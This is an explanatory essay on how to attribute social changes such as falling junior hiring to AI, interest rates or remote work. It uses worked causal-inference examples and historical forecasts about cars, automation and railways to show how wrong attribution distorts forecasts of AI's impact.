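# Attributing social change to the right technology in forecasts of AI impact

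## What it means to credit a social change to a technology

Attributing a social change to a technology means identifying the technology as the cause of all or part of that change. Historians do this when they credit railways with a country's growth, and economists do it when they estimate how many jobs a machine eliminated. Attribution is hard mostly because new technologies usually appear in the same years as other inventions, recessions, wars and changes of habit, so a change that follows a technology may have little to do with it. People who forecast the effects of AI rely on attribution both when they reason from what earlier technologies did and when they reason from what AI appears to be doing already.

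A current dispute about young office workers shows how hard it is to credit a social change to one technology. In the United States, unemployment among recent college graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026). Employers hired fewer beginners for office jobs in the early 2020s, and economists disagree about why. One possible cause is generative AI, which most people first encountered through ChatGPT in November 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records to show that young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI were falling behind their peers, but they don't claim that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the drop in hiring to the interest-rate rises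 that began in March 2022. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point to working from home. All three shocks hit largely the same occupations within about three years, and the three explanations could each be partly right.

### The basic terms

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology, with everything else free to adjust. For AI and copywriting, it is the number of junior copywriters agencies would employ today if nobody had built a language model. Adjustment matters because people who lack a technology adapt in other ways. A town that never got a railway, for example, might have dug a canal.

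*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that no experiment compares a world with AI to one without. Researchers therefore need a stand-in for the world without AI, and the simplest is a continuation of the earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005–19 path, roughly 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. That gap combines the effects of everything that has pushed white-collar employment off that path. The researchers who made the estimate named higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as possible contributors alongside AI.

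A confounder is a factor that is linked to the technology and also affects the outcome, so an analyst can mistake its effect for the technology's. Remote work is the obvious candidate. Lambert and Schindler found that the occupations most exposed to AI are very often the ones that moved to working from home, so a fall in junior hiring caused by remote work would look like an AI effect even if AI had no effect. A review from the research institute Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other ways in which AI-exposed occupations might differ from the rest.

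A mediator is a step on the causal path from a technology to its outcome. Emanuel (2026) argued in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* that remote work may reduce junior hiring because it makes mentoring harder. Mentoring is then a mediator, and an analyst who compared only firms with equal amounts of it would miss part of remote work's effect. To estimate the whole effect, an analyst should adjust for confounders but not for mediators. However, the data don't show which is which. A firm's total headcount, for instance, might fall because borrowing got expensive (a confounder) or because the firm's new AI system let it shrink (a mediator). Adjusting for headcount removes both the influence of borrowing costs and the part of the AI system's effect that comes through headcount.

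Technologies are complementary when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that firms bought personal computers in the 1980s but saw little measurable return until the late 1990s, after they had added business software, retraining and reorganisation. The eventual gain is hard to divide between the computer and the software because it depended on both.

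AI exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone there uses it. AI adoption is the actual use of AI by a firm or worker. If a language model could handle all of a payroll clerk's tasks but the firm has never bought one, the clerk has high exposure and no adoption. Brookings notes that several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on exposure and low on current use. A study that sorts jobs by exposure therefore shows what happened to jobs that AI could affect, but concluding that AI caused the change takes a further argument.

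### Comparing two changes

Much of the evidence on AI and jobs rests on difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used design in economics for drawing causal conclusions without an experiment. Its basic form needs only two groups and two dates. The numbers below are invented.

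| Junior workers employed (thousands) | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters (high AI exposure) | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Plumbers (low AI exposure) | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −10 |

Copywriters lost 15,000 jobs over the same years that junior plumbers, whose work AI does not do, lost 5,000. Something other than AI was therefore evidently reducing junior employment. The method assumes that copywriters would also have lost 5,000 jobs without AI, which would have left 95,000 copywriting jobs. The estimated effect of AI is the loss of the other 10,000.

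The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call parallel trends. If higher interest rates hurt advertising more than plumbing, the assumption fails and part of the 10,000 is due to interest rates. Wang and colleagues call the assumption fundamentally untestable, since it concerns what would have happened to the affected group without AI.

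Researchers can look at earlier years. Suppose that in 2019 there were 106,000 junior copywriters and 100,000 junior plumbers. Between 2019 and 2022, when hardly anyone was using generative AI, copywriters lost 6,000 jobs and plumbers lost none. This is a pre-trend, a difference in the groups' paths before the technology arrived. Running the calculation on those earlier years is one kind of placebo test, which checks for an apparent effect where the technology could not have had one. The result should have been zero, but it was −6,000. If copywriting was already in decline and would have lost another 6,000 jobs by 2025 anyway, only 4,000 of the original 10,000 can be attributed to AI.

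Real studies run into this. Wang and colleagues re-examined the effect of minimum wages on teenage employment by comparing 584 US counties in states that raised their minimum in 2007 with 1,377 counties in states that had not. Teenage employment fell by 2.77% in the first group relative to the second, which looks like a cost of the policy. The same calculation for 2006, before those states had acted, gives −3.9%. Adjusting for the counties' observed characteristics moved the two figures to −3.66% and −3.8%, so if the earlier divergence simply carried on for another year, it accounts for the whole apparent effect. (It may not have carried on, of course. The test casts doubt on the estimate without showing that the true effect is zero.)

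Passing the placebo test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the groups may move in parallel for years and then diverge for a reason unrelated to the technology. Data from before the technology can't reveal a shock that arrives at about the same time as it, which is a particular problem for AI. Interest rates started rising only eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so a placebo test on 2017–2019 would not detect their effect. The choice of controls can also make the test misleading. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) shows that adjusting for a characteristic measured after the start of the placebo period can pull the placebo estimate towards zero and hide a real divergence.

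The technology may also affect the comparison group. Suppose that AI pushed 3,000 would-be copywriters into plumbing. Without AI there would have been 92,000 junior plumbers in 2025 and, on parallel trends, 92,000 junior copywriters, so AI's true effect on copywriting is a loss of 7,000 jobs. The table gives 10,000 because it counts the 3,000 movers twice, as a loss in one row and a gain in the other. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, but employment in comparison groups does change. In the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment of the more exposed young workers fell by about 11% while employment of the less exposed grew by about 10%, so nearly half of the reported 19% shortfall reflects growth in the comparison group.

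### Three questions that people run together

"Did AI do this?" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Crediting a social change to a technology can mean only that the technology contributed to it. One well-documented agency that bought an AI writing system and then stopped hiring juniors would be enough to show this, but a forecaster could learn almost nothing from it about national hiring figures.

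Crediting a social change to a technology can mean estimating how much of the change it caused, which requires a counterfactual. Emanuel and two co-authors, for example, estimated that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The other 36% covers every other cause, not just AI, as well as any error in the estimate. Shares of this kind also don't have to add up to 100%. When two causes reinforce each other, removing either one may undo most of the change, so separate studies could correctly assign more than half of it to each.

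Crediting a change to a technology can also mean that the change would not have happened without it. Suppose AI took over the work of 10,000 copywriters, but agencies without AI would have sent 7,000 of those jobs abroad by 2025. AI displaced all 10,000 copywriters, but only 3,000 of the jobs would have been saved without it. The comparison with plumbers would not reveal this, because plumbing work can't be sent abroad. The 10,000 figure matters for explaining why a particular copywriter lost a job, but forecasters usually want to know how different the world is because of AI, and for that the relevant figure is 3,000.

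### How a wrong attribution spoils a forecast

Crediting a change to the wrong technology can distort forecasts that rely on historical comparison. A forecaster takes the effect of an earlier technology and scales it up or down depending on how much they expect AI to matter. Suppose historians credit a past invention with 10% of a country's growth over a few decades, but half of that would have happened without it. A forecaster who expects AI to matter twice as much will predict 20%, when the correct historical figure of 5% would have led to a prediction of 10%. Better data on AI won't fix this, because the mistake is in the historical estimate.

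Forecasters can also credit a technology with too little. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A forecaster who judged computers by that year's statistics would have assumed an effect near zero in later forecasts, about a decade before the returns showed up. Brookings asks researchers to state which historical experiences they think apply to AI and why. That seems right, though even an apt analogy will mislead if researchers are wrong about the earlier technology's effect.

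The other route is to extrapolate a present trend whose cause is temporary. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, then stopped, as Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) recounts. Suppose those increases caused half of the copywriters' 10,000 job losses. A forecaster who attributes all the losses to AI and extends the trend for another three years would predict a total loss of 20,000 jobs by 2028. If the jobs lost to higher interest rates return while AI continues to eliminate jobs at the same pace, the total loss in 2028 would be 10,000.

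Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that between May 2022 and May 2026 US job postings generally fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Over the last year of that period, however, those occupations generally rebounded most. Postings for software developers rose by almost 15% from late February 2025 while postings overall fell by 7%, although developer postings remained about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. A forecaster who had extended the earlier decline from early 2025 would have got the direction wrong. The reversal does not establish what caused the decline, since it is consistent with both a fading interest-rate shock and newer AI tools creating demand for people who can use them. It is also weak evidence that prospects have improved for beginners, because senior roles made up 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and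 May 2026.

A forecaster can just as easily make the opposite mistake. One who attributes the whole decline to interest rates will predict a full recovery and miss an AI effect that is small now but growing.

### Why the cause matters for policy

If high interest rates held back junior hiring, cheaper borrowing should revive much of it, and retraining young copywriters for other trades would waste money because their jobs were about to return. If AI is responsible, cheaper borrowing may not be the right response. In *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Cook warned that ordinary monetary policy may be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, and suggested that education and workforce policy might suit the problem better. If remote work is responsible, most of the changes would have to come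 from employers, since neither a rate cut nor a retraining grant would seat beginners near colleagues who can teach them the job. In University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* (2026), Schindler recommends that employers redesign hybrid work around training, mentoring and collaboration.

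## Why the effects of technologies that arrive together are hard to divide

Interest rates, working from home and AI may each explain part of the fall in junior hiring, but the size of each part is hard to determine for two reasons. First, the causes may be correlated, as these three are, since they affect largely the same occupations. Better data can separate correlated causes. Second, the causes may also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the others are present. This is the deeper problem, because there may be no single correct way to divide the fall among them, however good the data.

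### Correlated causes

Consider a researcher who scores every occupation twice, once for AI exposure and once for how easily people can do the job from home. Both scores are standardised, so the average is zero and one unit is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). The researcher wants to explain the percentage change in junior employment, and the truth is

change = *a* × remote-work exposure + *b* × AI exposure + other influences

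where the other influences are unrelated to either score. If the researcher ignores remote work and compares occupations by AI exposure alone, the estimated effect of AI will on average be

*b* + *a* × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. The extra term, *a* × *r*, is the omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the omitted cause has no effect or is uncorrelated with the included one.

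Researchers have measured a correlation of 0.77 between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI. If remote work has a true effect of −5 and AI has none, a study of AI alone will find an effect of 0 + (−5 × 0.77), or about −3.85. Adding more occupations will make the researcher more confident in this wrong number without correcting it. If AI had the whole effect instead, a study of remote work alone would find −3.85 for remote work. If each had a true effect of −2.5, each single-cause study would find about −4.4. A reader who added the two findings would get about −8.9, although an occupation one unit higher on both scores loses only 5.

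The obvious remedy is to include both scores in one regression, which estimates the effect of each score while holding the other fixed. This removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise. They now depend on occupations where one score is high and the other is low, such as jobs that people can do from home but that AI can't do, and at a correlation of 0.77 there aren't many of those. Compared with uncorrelated scores, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*²), which is about 1.6 here. An estimate of −4 is fairly clear evidence of an effect if its standard error is 1.5, but it could easily be due to chance if the standard error is 2.4. Regaining the lost precision would take about two and a half times as many occupations, and the number of occupations in a country is limited.

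The chance errors in the two estimates also tend to offset each other. When the regression overstates the harm from AI, it usually understates the harm from remote work. A study can therefore estimate the combined effect of AI and remote work fairly precisely and still provide little evidence about how much of it each caused. If each estimate would have had a standard error of 1 with uncorrelated scores, the correlated scores give a standard error of about 1.1 for the sum of the two effects and about 2.9 for the difference between them.

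Measurement error makes the effects harder to divide, because a regression tends to give too little credit to the cause measured with more noise. In the earlier case, remote work has an effect of −5, AI has none, and their true correlation is 0.77. If half of the variation in the recorded remote-work score is noise, a regression with both scores will, on average, credit remote work with about −2.0 and AI with about −2.7. The noise hides part of remote work's effect, and the regression attributes much of that part to AI exposure, which is correlated with the true remote-work score. The noise also lowers the recorded correlation to 0.54, so the two causes look easier to separate than they are.

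AI exposure scores are a proxy for the use of AI, and scores for how easily a job can be done from home are a proxy for where people actually worked. When a researcher puts both scores into one regression, the cause that appears to matter more may just be the one that was measured better. The researcher can't tell without some idea of how noisy each score is, for example from a second independent measure of the same thing.

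### Interacting causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic statement of the problem of interaction in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974). He separated two tasks that people often confuse: finding out which of two alternative causes produced a result, and dividing up a result that several causes produced together. If two workers each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

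Some questions about how much each cause contributed to an effect do have answers. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010) starts by asking whether a particle accelerates more because of gravity or because of electricity, which is a sensible question in classical physics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical one. A physicist can calculate each without knowing the other and then compare them, since both are forces and they add. We know of no similar law that gives a computer's contribution to a firm's output independently of the software the firm runs on it.

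Some invented numbers for Lewontin's plants show what goes wrong. A field yields the following number of sacks of grain:

| | Without irrigation | With irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Without fertiliser | 100 | 106 |
| With fertiliser | 104 | 130 |

Fertiliser and irrigation together add 30 sacks to a farmer's harvest. If the farmer fertilises first, fertiliser adds 4 sacks and irrigation then adds 26. If the farmer irrigates first, irrigation adds 6 and fertiliser then adds 24. So fertiliser adds either 4 sacks or 24, depending on the order, even though we know the exact yield with neither technology, with each alone and with both.

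Starting from the finished result doesn't divide the gain either. Of the fully equipped field's 30 extra sacks, 4 need only fertiliser, 6 need only irrigation and 20 need both. Taking fertiliser away therefore loses 24 sacks, or 80% of the gain, and taking irrigation away loses 26, or 87%. Both figures correctly measure how much of the gain depended on each technology, but they add up to 167% because each includes the 20 sacks that need both.

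Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. The share of cases they credit to an exposure, such as smoking, is called its attributable fraction. Some people develop lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Epidemiologists call this synergism, which Pearce and Greenland explain in *On the evolution of concepts* (2022) means that some cases of the disease need both factors. Greenland and Robins (1988) point out in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that such people count towards both the fraction for smoking and the fraction for asbestos. Among people exposed to both, the two fractions sum to more than one. If each responsible party paid compensation according to its own fraction, the victim could receive more than the whole loss.

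### Ways of sharing out the joint part

The best-known way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. It averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. Fertiliser gets 14 sacks, the average of 4 and 24, and irrigation gets 16, the average of 6 and 26, for a total of 30.

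Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares sum to the total and that contributors who always add the same amount get the same share. These are rules about fairness, which makes them attractive to partners dividing money, but they don't describe anything that happens in the field. In this example, the Shapley value gives each technology its solo effect plus half of the 20 sacks that need both. Giving all 20 to irrigation would also be consistent with every yield a farmer could measure.

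The shares also depend on what we count as one technology. Suppose irrigation needs a pump and a set of channels, and neither is any use without the other. If we count the pump and the channels as separate inventions, the Shapley value gives fertiliser 10.7 sacks instead of 14, even though nothing about the field or the fertiliser has changed. This is a serious problem for measuring AI's share of a change, because we could count "AI" as one technology or separately count chips, data centres, models and the software that connects them to a firm's files.

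Greenland and Robins reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. They supposed that one party pays for some proportion of the jointly caused cases and the other pays for the rest, and they argued that choosing the proportion is a legal problem, not a scientific one. For fertiliser and irrigation, the Shapley value sets that proportion at one half. American courts in asbestos cases had in effect set it at one, since the party responsible for the asbestos usually compensated smokers with lung cancer in full.

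*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* instead proposes dividing the total according to an ordering of the causes. This is reasonable when the ordering reflects how the causes work, for example when one risk factor leads to the next. The order in which technologies arrived is a poor substitute, because it would credit fertiliser with 4 sacks in a village that got fertiliser first and 24 in a neighbouring village that got it later.

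### Why explaining variation doesn't help

Researchers often avoid the problem by asking how much of the *variation* in an outcome each cause explains. The standard tool, analysis of variance, splits the spread of outcomes across a population into a part for each cause and a part for their interaction. In a region where half the fields have fertiliser, and half the fields with fertiliser and half those without it have irrigation, it would assign 36% of the variance in yields to fertiliser, 46% to irrigation and 18% to the interaction.

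Lewontin objected that such figures describe one population at one time. If every farmer in the region installs irrigation, irrigation will explain none of the variation in yields and fertiliser will explain all of it, although both work as before. Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation does not always reduce the total. In the invented fields, the variance of yields is 138 when half the fields have irrigation and 144 when they all do, because fertiliser makes a bigger difference on irrigated land.

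The method recovers causes correctly if effects are additive, meaning that each cause adds the same amount whatever the level of the other. Defenders of the additive assumption often call it a good first approximation, and sometimes it is. If the field with both technologies had yielded 111 sacks, fertiliser would have added 4 or 5 sacks depending on the order, a difference few people would care about. Lewontin replied that such an approximation holds only near the conditions in which researchers made it. A small interaction within the observed range is weak evidence that the interaction stays small outside that range, where AI forecasters need the approximation to hold.

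Later writers have mostly argued about how far the criticism goes. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one cause may matter more than another across a whole population, but argues that analysis of variance is the wrong way to measure this. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate statistical effects from the measurable factors behind them. Neither objection supports treating a cause's share of the variance as its share of the credit for an outcome.

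### Causes that only bring a change forward

Attributable fractions also have a weakness involving time. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played some causal role. The copywriters whose jobs would have gone abroad anyway are etiologic cases but not excess ones.

In one example, 24 people in a group exposed to radiation develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. Perhaps the radiation brought every case forward by five years, moving six of them inside the 20-year period, and so contributed to all 24. Or perhaps it caused six cases outright and played no part in the other 18. The excess fraction is 25% either way, but the etiologic fraction is 100% on the first account and 25% on the second. Researchers could not distinguish the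 two accounts even with a perfect unexposed comparison group, because it would show only that 18 cases would have occurred anyway. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia.

Job losses can work the same way. If AI ends a set of jobs in 2026 that outsourcing would have ended by 2031, a comparison in 2027 will correctly show a large effect of AI, and one in 2032 will correctly show none. An estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed therefore needs to state the date it applies to. For changes that were coming anyway, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring how much time the exposure took away, such as years of life lost. For jobs, the equivalent would be years of employment lost.

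### Questions that survive interaction

When technologies interact, the question "what share of the change was due to AI?" has no unique answer, but we can still answer several useful questions. We can ask what adding AI does to a world that already has computers, networks and habits of remote work. This is the right question for most forecasts, because decisions about introducing AI are made in a world that already has the internet. Similarly, fertiliser adds 24 sacks on land that already has irrigation, and that number doesn't depend on a convention for dividing the gain. We can also ask what AI and remote work did together, or whether AI does more in firms where people work remotely.

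However, the answer holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Fertiliser raises the average yield by 6 sacks where 10% of fields have irrigation, and by 22 where 90% do. Greenland and Robins make the same point with the gene for phenylketonuria, which can cause severe mental disability only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. The fraction of disability attributable to the gene depends on the population as much as on the gene, and approaches zero in a population that eats little phenylalanine.

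The effects of technologies are especially hard to divide because inventors keep adding complements. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg observed in *Technological interdependence in the American economy* (1983) that a new technology's contribution to productivity is linked to other, less obvious technologies. His 1996 paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change* uses the laser as an example. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on it because light waves had never mattered to communications. Their reluctance was reasonable, since the optical fibre of the early 1960s was too primitive to carry telephone calls. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

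In 1966 the laser was worth roughly nothing to telephone companies, and an accurate measurement of its value then would have been useless as a forecast. Rosenberg argues that the impact of one invention often depends on another that may not exist yet, and that large productivity gains seldom come from a single innovation. Electric power, for instance, needed redesigned factories. His evidence is anecdotal, as he admits, and he picked his examples from technologies that turned out to matter. They show that a complement can transform an invention's value, but not how often this happens. A careful measurement of AI's effect in today's firms may therefore be too low for 2030 if firms develop the right complements, and there is no reliable way to know in advance whether they will.

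### Controls that lie on the causal path

The effects of complementary technologies are also hard to separate because one technology may give rise to another. Rosenberg notes that after the dynamo was introduced in the early 1880s, cheap electricity prompted a search for devices that could use it, which eventually led to the widespread use of electric motors. Motors therefore mediate the dynamo's effect, and a researcher who treated them as a separate technology and held them fixed would miss much of that effect.

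Suppose adopting AI directly reduces a firm's junior hires by 4, and reduces them by another 6 because the firm reorganises into smaller teams. The total effect is 10 fewer hires. If a researcher compares only firms that reorganised, the estimate misses the 6 and is 4 at best.

Comparing only reorganised firms may mislead further, because those without AI must have had some other reason to reorganise. Perhaps they were short of money, which by itself led them to hire 3 fewer juniors. Among the reorganised firms, those with AI then hire 10 fewer juniors than they otherwise would have (4 directly and 6 through reorganisation), and those without AI hire 9 fewer (6 through reorganisation and 3 for lack of money). The comparison puts the effect of AI at 1 fewer junior, when the total effect is 10 and the direct effect is 4. A different hidden reason for reorganising could make the estimate too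 large instead.

Leaving out every possible mediator isn't safe either, because some, like a firm's headcount, can also be confounders. The share of staff who work remotely may be both. Going remote in 2020 may have made it easier for a firm to adopt AI tools later and also reduced its junior hiring, whether or not it adopted them. AI tools may in turn have led firms to let more people work from home. If so, adjusting for the remote share in 2025 removes part of AI's effect, while not adjusting for it attributes some of the effect of remote work to AI.

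Adoption dates can help researchers separate the effects. If a firm adopted AI in 2023, a researcher can adjust for the share of its employees who worked remotely in 2022, which AI could not yet have influenced. Researchers must still argue about which variables to measure before adoption, so economists can disagree even over a common control such as education.

Most firms adopt AI gradually, though, so no single date comes before all of the adoption. A firm's remote share in 2024 may be partly a result of the AI tools it bought in 2023 and partly a reason for the ones it bought in 2025. James Robins worked on the same problem in studies of industrial workers. Workers made ill by a hazardous substance tended to leave the job, so being employed was a result of past exposure, a condition of further exposure and a sign of good health. In 1986 Robins published a method that handles such feedback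 by modelling each period in turn and adjusting at every step only for what had already happened. It requires a record of both adoption and the control variable in every period, and it assumes that the record includes every important confounder.

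## Past forecasts that credited or blamed a technology

People forecast the effects of inventions long before economists had ways to separate one cause from another. We now know the outcomes of many of those forecasts, so we can ask whether the predicted change happened and whether the named technology caused it. A forecaster can correctly predict a change but attribute it to the wrong technology.

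### Ogburn and the growth of suburbs

The sociologist William Ogburn tried to make such forecasting systematic. He directed the research for two American government reports, *Recent Social Trends* (1933) and *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937). The second tried to identify inventions that would affect life in the United States over the following 10 to 25 years. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, shows that Ogburn did not expect each social change to have one technological cause. He thought that an invention has many effects, and that the effects of several inventions often converge on one institution. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he therefore studied aviation by listing the effects of the aeroplane, but studied cities and families by looking for every invention that had acted on them.

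The growth of suburbs shows why the second direction matters. In March 1896, the magazine *Horseless Age* predicted that the car would make suburbs easier to reach and hurt the business of raising horses, as *Automobile and American Life* (2014) recounts. The 1937 report described the metropolitan area, which the car had encouraged, as still in its infancy, according to the newspaper article *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*. Both forecasts were right about the change, as the share of Americans living in suburbs rose from about 15% in 1940 to about 38% in 1970.

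It is less clear that the car was responsible for suburban growth. *An Overview of Suburbanization* dates the first American railway and horsecar suburbs to 1830. The University of Chicago Library's *The Automobile* describes early cities with a radius of three to five miles, which electric trolleys and elevated railways extended to 12 or 15 miles from the 1890s. Suburbs were therefore already growing strongly before the car, and a historian who credits the car with all their growth after 1910 includes some that trams had started. An economic model in *A Quantitative Analysis of Suburbanization and the Diffusion of the Automobile* can account for 60% of suburban growth between 1940 and 1970, but that figure combines the car's effect with those of rising incomes, travel costs and urban population growth. Cheaper cars and higher incomes mattered most, and their effects are hard to separate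 because richer families bought more cars.

Ogburn suggested a way to put numbers on the shares. If four influences converge on a change, he wrote in 1952, a single invention among them has a quarter of the influence. If six converge on the next change in the chain, the original invention has a tenth of the influence on that change. He seems to have added the four and the six, but multiplying along the chain would have given one twenty-fourth. Neither figure is a measurement, because counting influences assumes that they all matter equally and, like the Shapley value, depends on what we treat as one invention.

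In 1945, Ogburn's colleague S. Colum Gilfillan gave a much better definition of an invention's effect: what people did with it minus what they would have done with its substitutes. This is essentially a counterfactual comparison. Applied to the car, it would mean working out how far the suburbs would have spread with only trams and commuter trains. But Godin notes that Ogburn did few empirical studies and no historical ones to check his views.

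Ogburn saw that when several technologies contribute to the same change, the change can be easier to predict, even though it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. If trams, cars and telephones all lead people to live farther from city centres, suburbs will probably grow even if one of the three has less effect than expected. A forecaster who only wants to know how large the suburbs will be in 1970 may not need to separate the effects, but a city official deciding whether to build roads or tramlines does, because that decision changes one cause and leaves the others alone.

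The 1937 report did less well when a forecast depended on a single invention succeeding. Its list of 13 inventions to watch included television, plastics, synthetic rubber and air conditioning, but also petrol made from coal, crops grown in trays and newspapers sent by radio to a machine in the home. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reproduces part of a 1947 article in which Ogburn explained why the radio newspaper was so hard to forecast. It competed with printed newspapers, which were cheap. The farmers who waited longest for delivery had the most to gain, but only those with electricity were likely to buy the machine, and they might spend the money on another invention instead.

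### Automation or weak demand

The 1937 report was also cautious about blaming machines for unemployment. It noted that production would have to rise above its 1929 level to employ a growing population even if industrial techniques stayed the same. The same reasoning became central to a larger dispute 25 years later.

American unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961 and was still above 5% at the end of 1963. Computers and automatic machine tools were spreading in the same years, and many people linked them to the unemployment. According to a summary in the New York Review of Books, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution considered automation a radical break from earlier mechanisation and thought technological change was accelerating. In Commentary's *Automation and the State*, Ben Seligman pointed out that output had recently grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the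 displaced, young and unskilled workers who needed them most.

Economic officials also disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Time's *The Economy* reported in 1961 that Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin wanted to retrain workers whose unemployment was "structural", meaning they did not fit the available jobs. Martin warned that stimulating demand to reduce this kind of unemployment would cause inflation. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers replied that the real problem was inadequate demand.

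These two diagnoses led to different forecasts. A large tax cut would mostly raise prices if workers lacked the right skills, but would mostly create jobs if customers lacked money. Killingsworth (1979) recalls in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* that the council's chairman told a Senate committee in October 1963 that a tax cut alone would reduce unemployment to 4%. Congress passed the tax cut in February 1964, when unemployment was 5.4%. By August, when President Johnson signed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, the rate was about 5.0%. It was 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966 and averaged 3.5% in 1969, even though the machines had not been removed.

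Only two of the commission's 14 members were economists, according to The New York Review of Books. One was Robert Solow, who later made the remark about computers and productivity. The commission concluded that technology helps determine which workers lose their jobs, but that the general level of demand matters far more for how many are affected and how long they stay unemployed. Its summary, "technology eliminates jobs, not work", is quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014).

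Technology still played a part in unemployment. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), Howard Bowen, chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, wrote that output per hour had grown by about 3% a year since 1947, compared with 2% over the previous 35 years, and that the labour force would soon be growing by 1.9% a year. With unchanged working hours, output would then have to grow by almost 5% a year just to keep unemployment from rising. At the earlier rate of productivity growth, a little under 4% would have been enough. Unemployment resulted from output growing more slowly than required, and technology had widened the gap by raising the required rate. The commission blamed weak demand because demand had fallen short and the government could change it.

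The fall in unemployment is good evidence against the claim that automation had made high unemployment unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that the tax cut worked, because the Vietnam War intensified during the same period. Military spending added to demand, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labour force. The timing somewhat supports the tax cut, since unemployment was already down to 4.4% in July 1965, when Johnson announced a large increase in troops. About 1 point of the 1.6-point fall had come by then. The rest has at least two causes, so the forecast that a tax cut would be enough by itself was never tested separately from the effects of the war. Martin's worry about prices also had some basis, as inflation rose from under 2% in 1965 to more than 5% in 1969.

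Seligman's point about particular groups also holds. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, according to Bowen, and American factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs in 1966 than at the end of the Korean War. Black workers displaced by farm machinery were reaching the cities just as the factory jobs they could have taken were disappearing. A national unemployment rate of 3.8% is compatible with all of this. Similarly, a low national rate today couldn't show whether AI has reduced the hiring of young office workers.

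### The railway as a guide to space flight

While the automation commission was at work, NASA was paying historians to try a different kind of forecast, based on analogy with an earlier technology. *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish, studied the effects of railways on American business, politics and imagination for what they might suggest about the effects of space flight.

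In *Railroads as an Analogy to the Space Effort* (1966), the economic historian Robert Fogel challenged the assumption that railways had transformed the economy, which people relied on when they hoped space flight would do the same. His research suggested that the United States could have grown nearly as fast with canals and wagons. If so, the analogy pointed to a modest economic return from space. Fogel's figure for railways is disputed, but an error in either direction would carry over to the forecast for space.

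Choosing railways also directed attention to transport. Much of the commercial value of space has since come from satellites that carry information, such as telephone calls, television and navigation signals. A historian who had picked the telegraph might have done better, but that choice would have been hard to defend in 1965.

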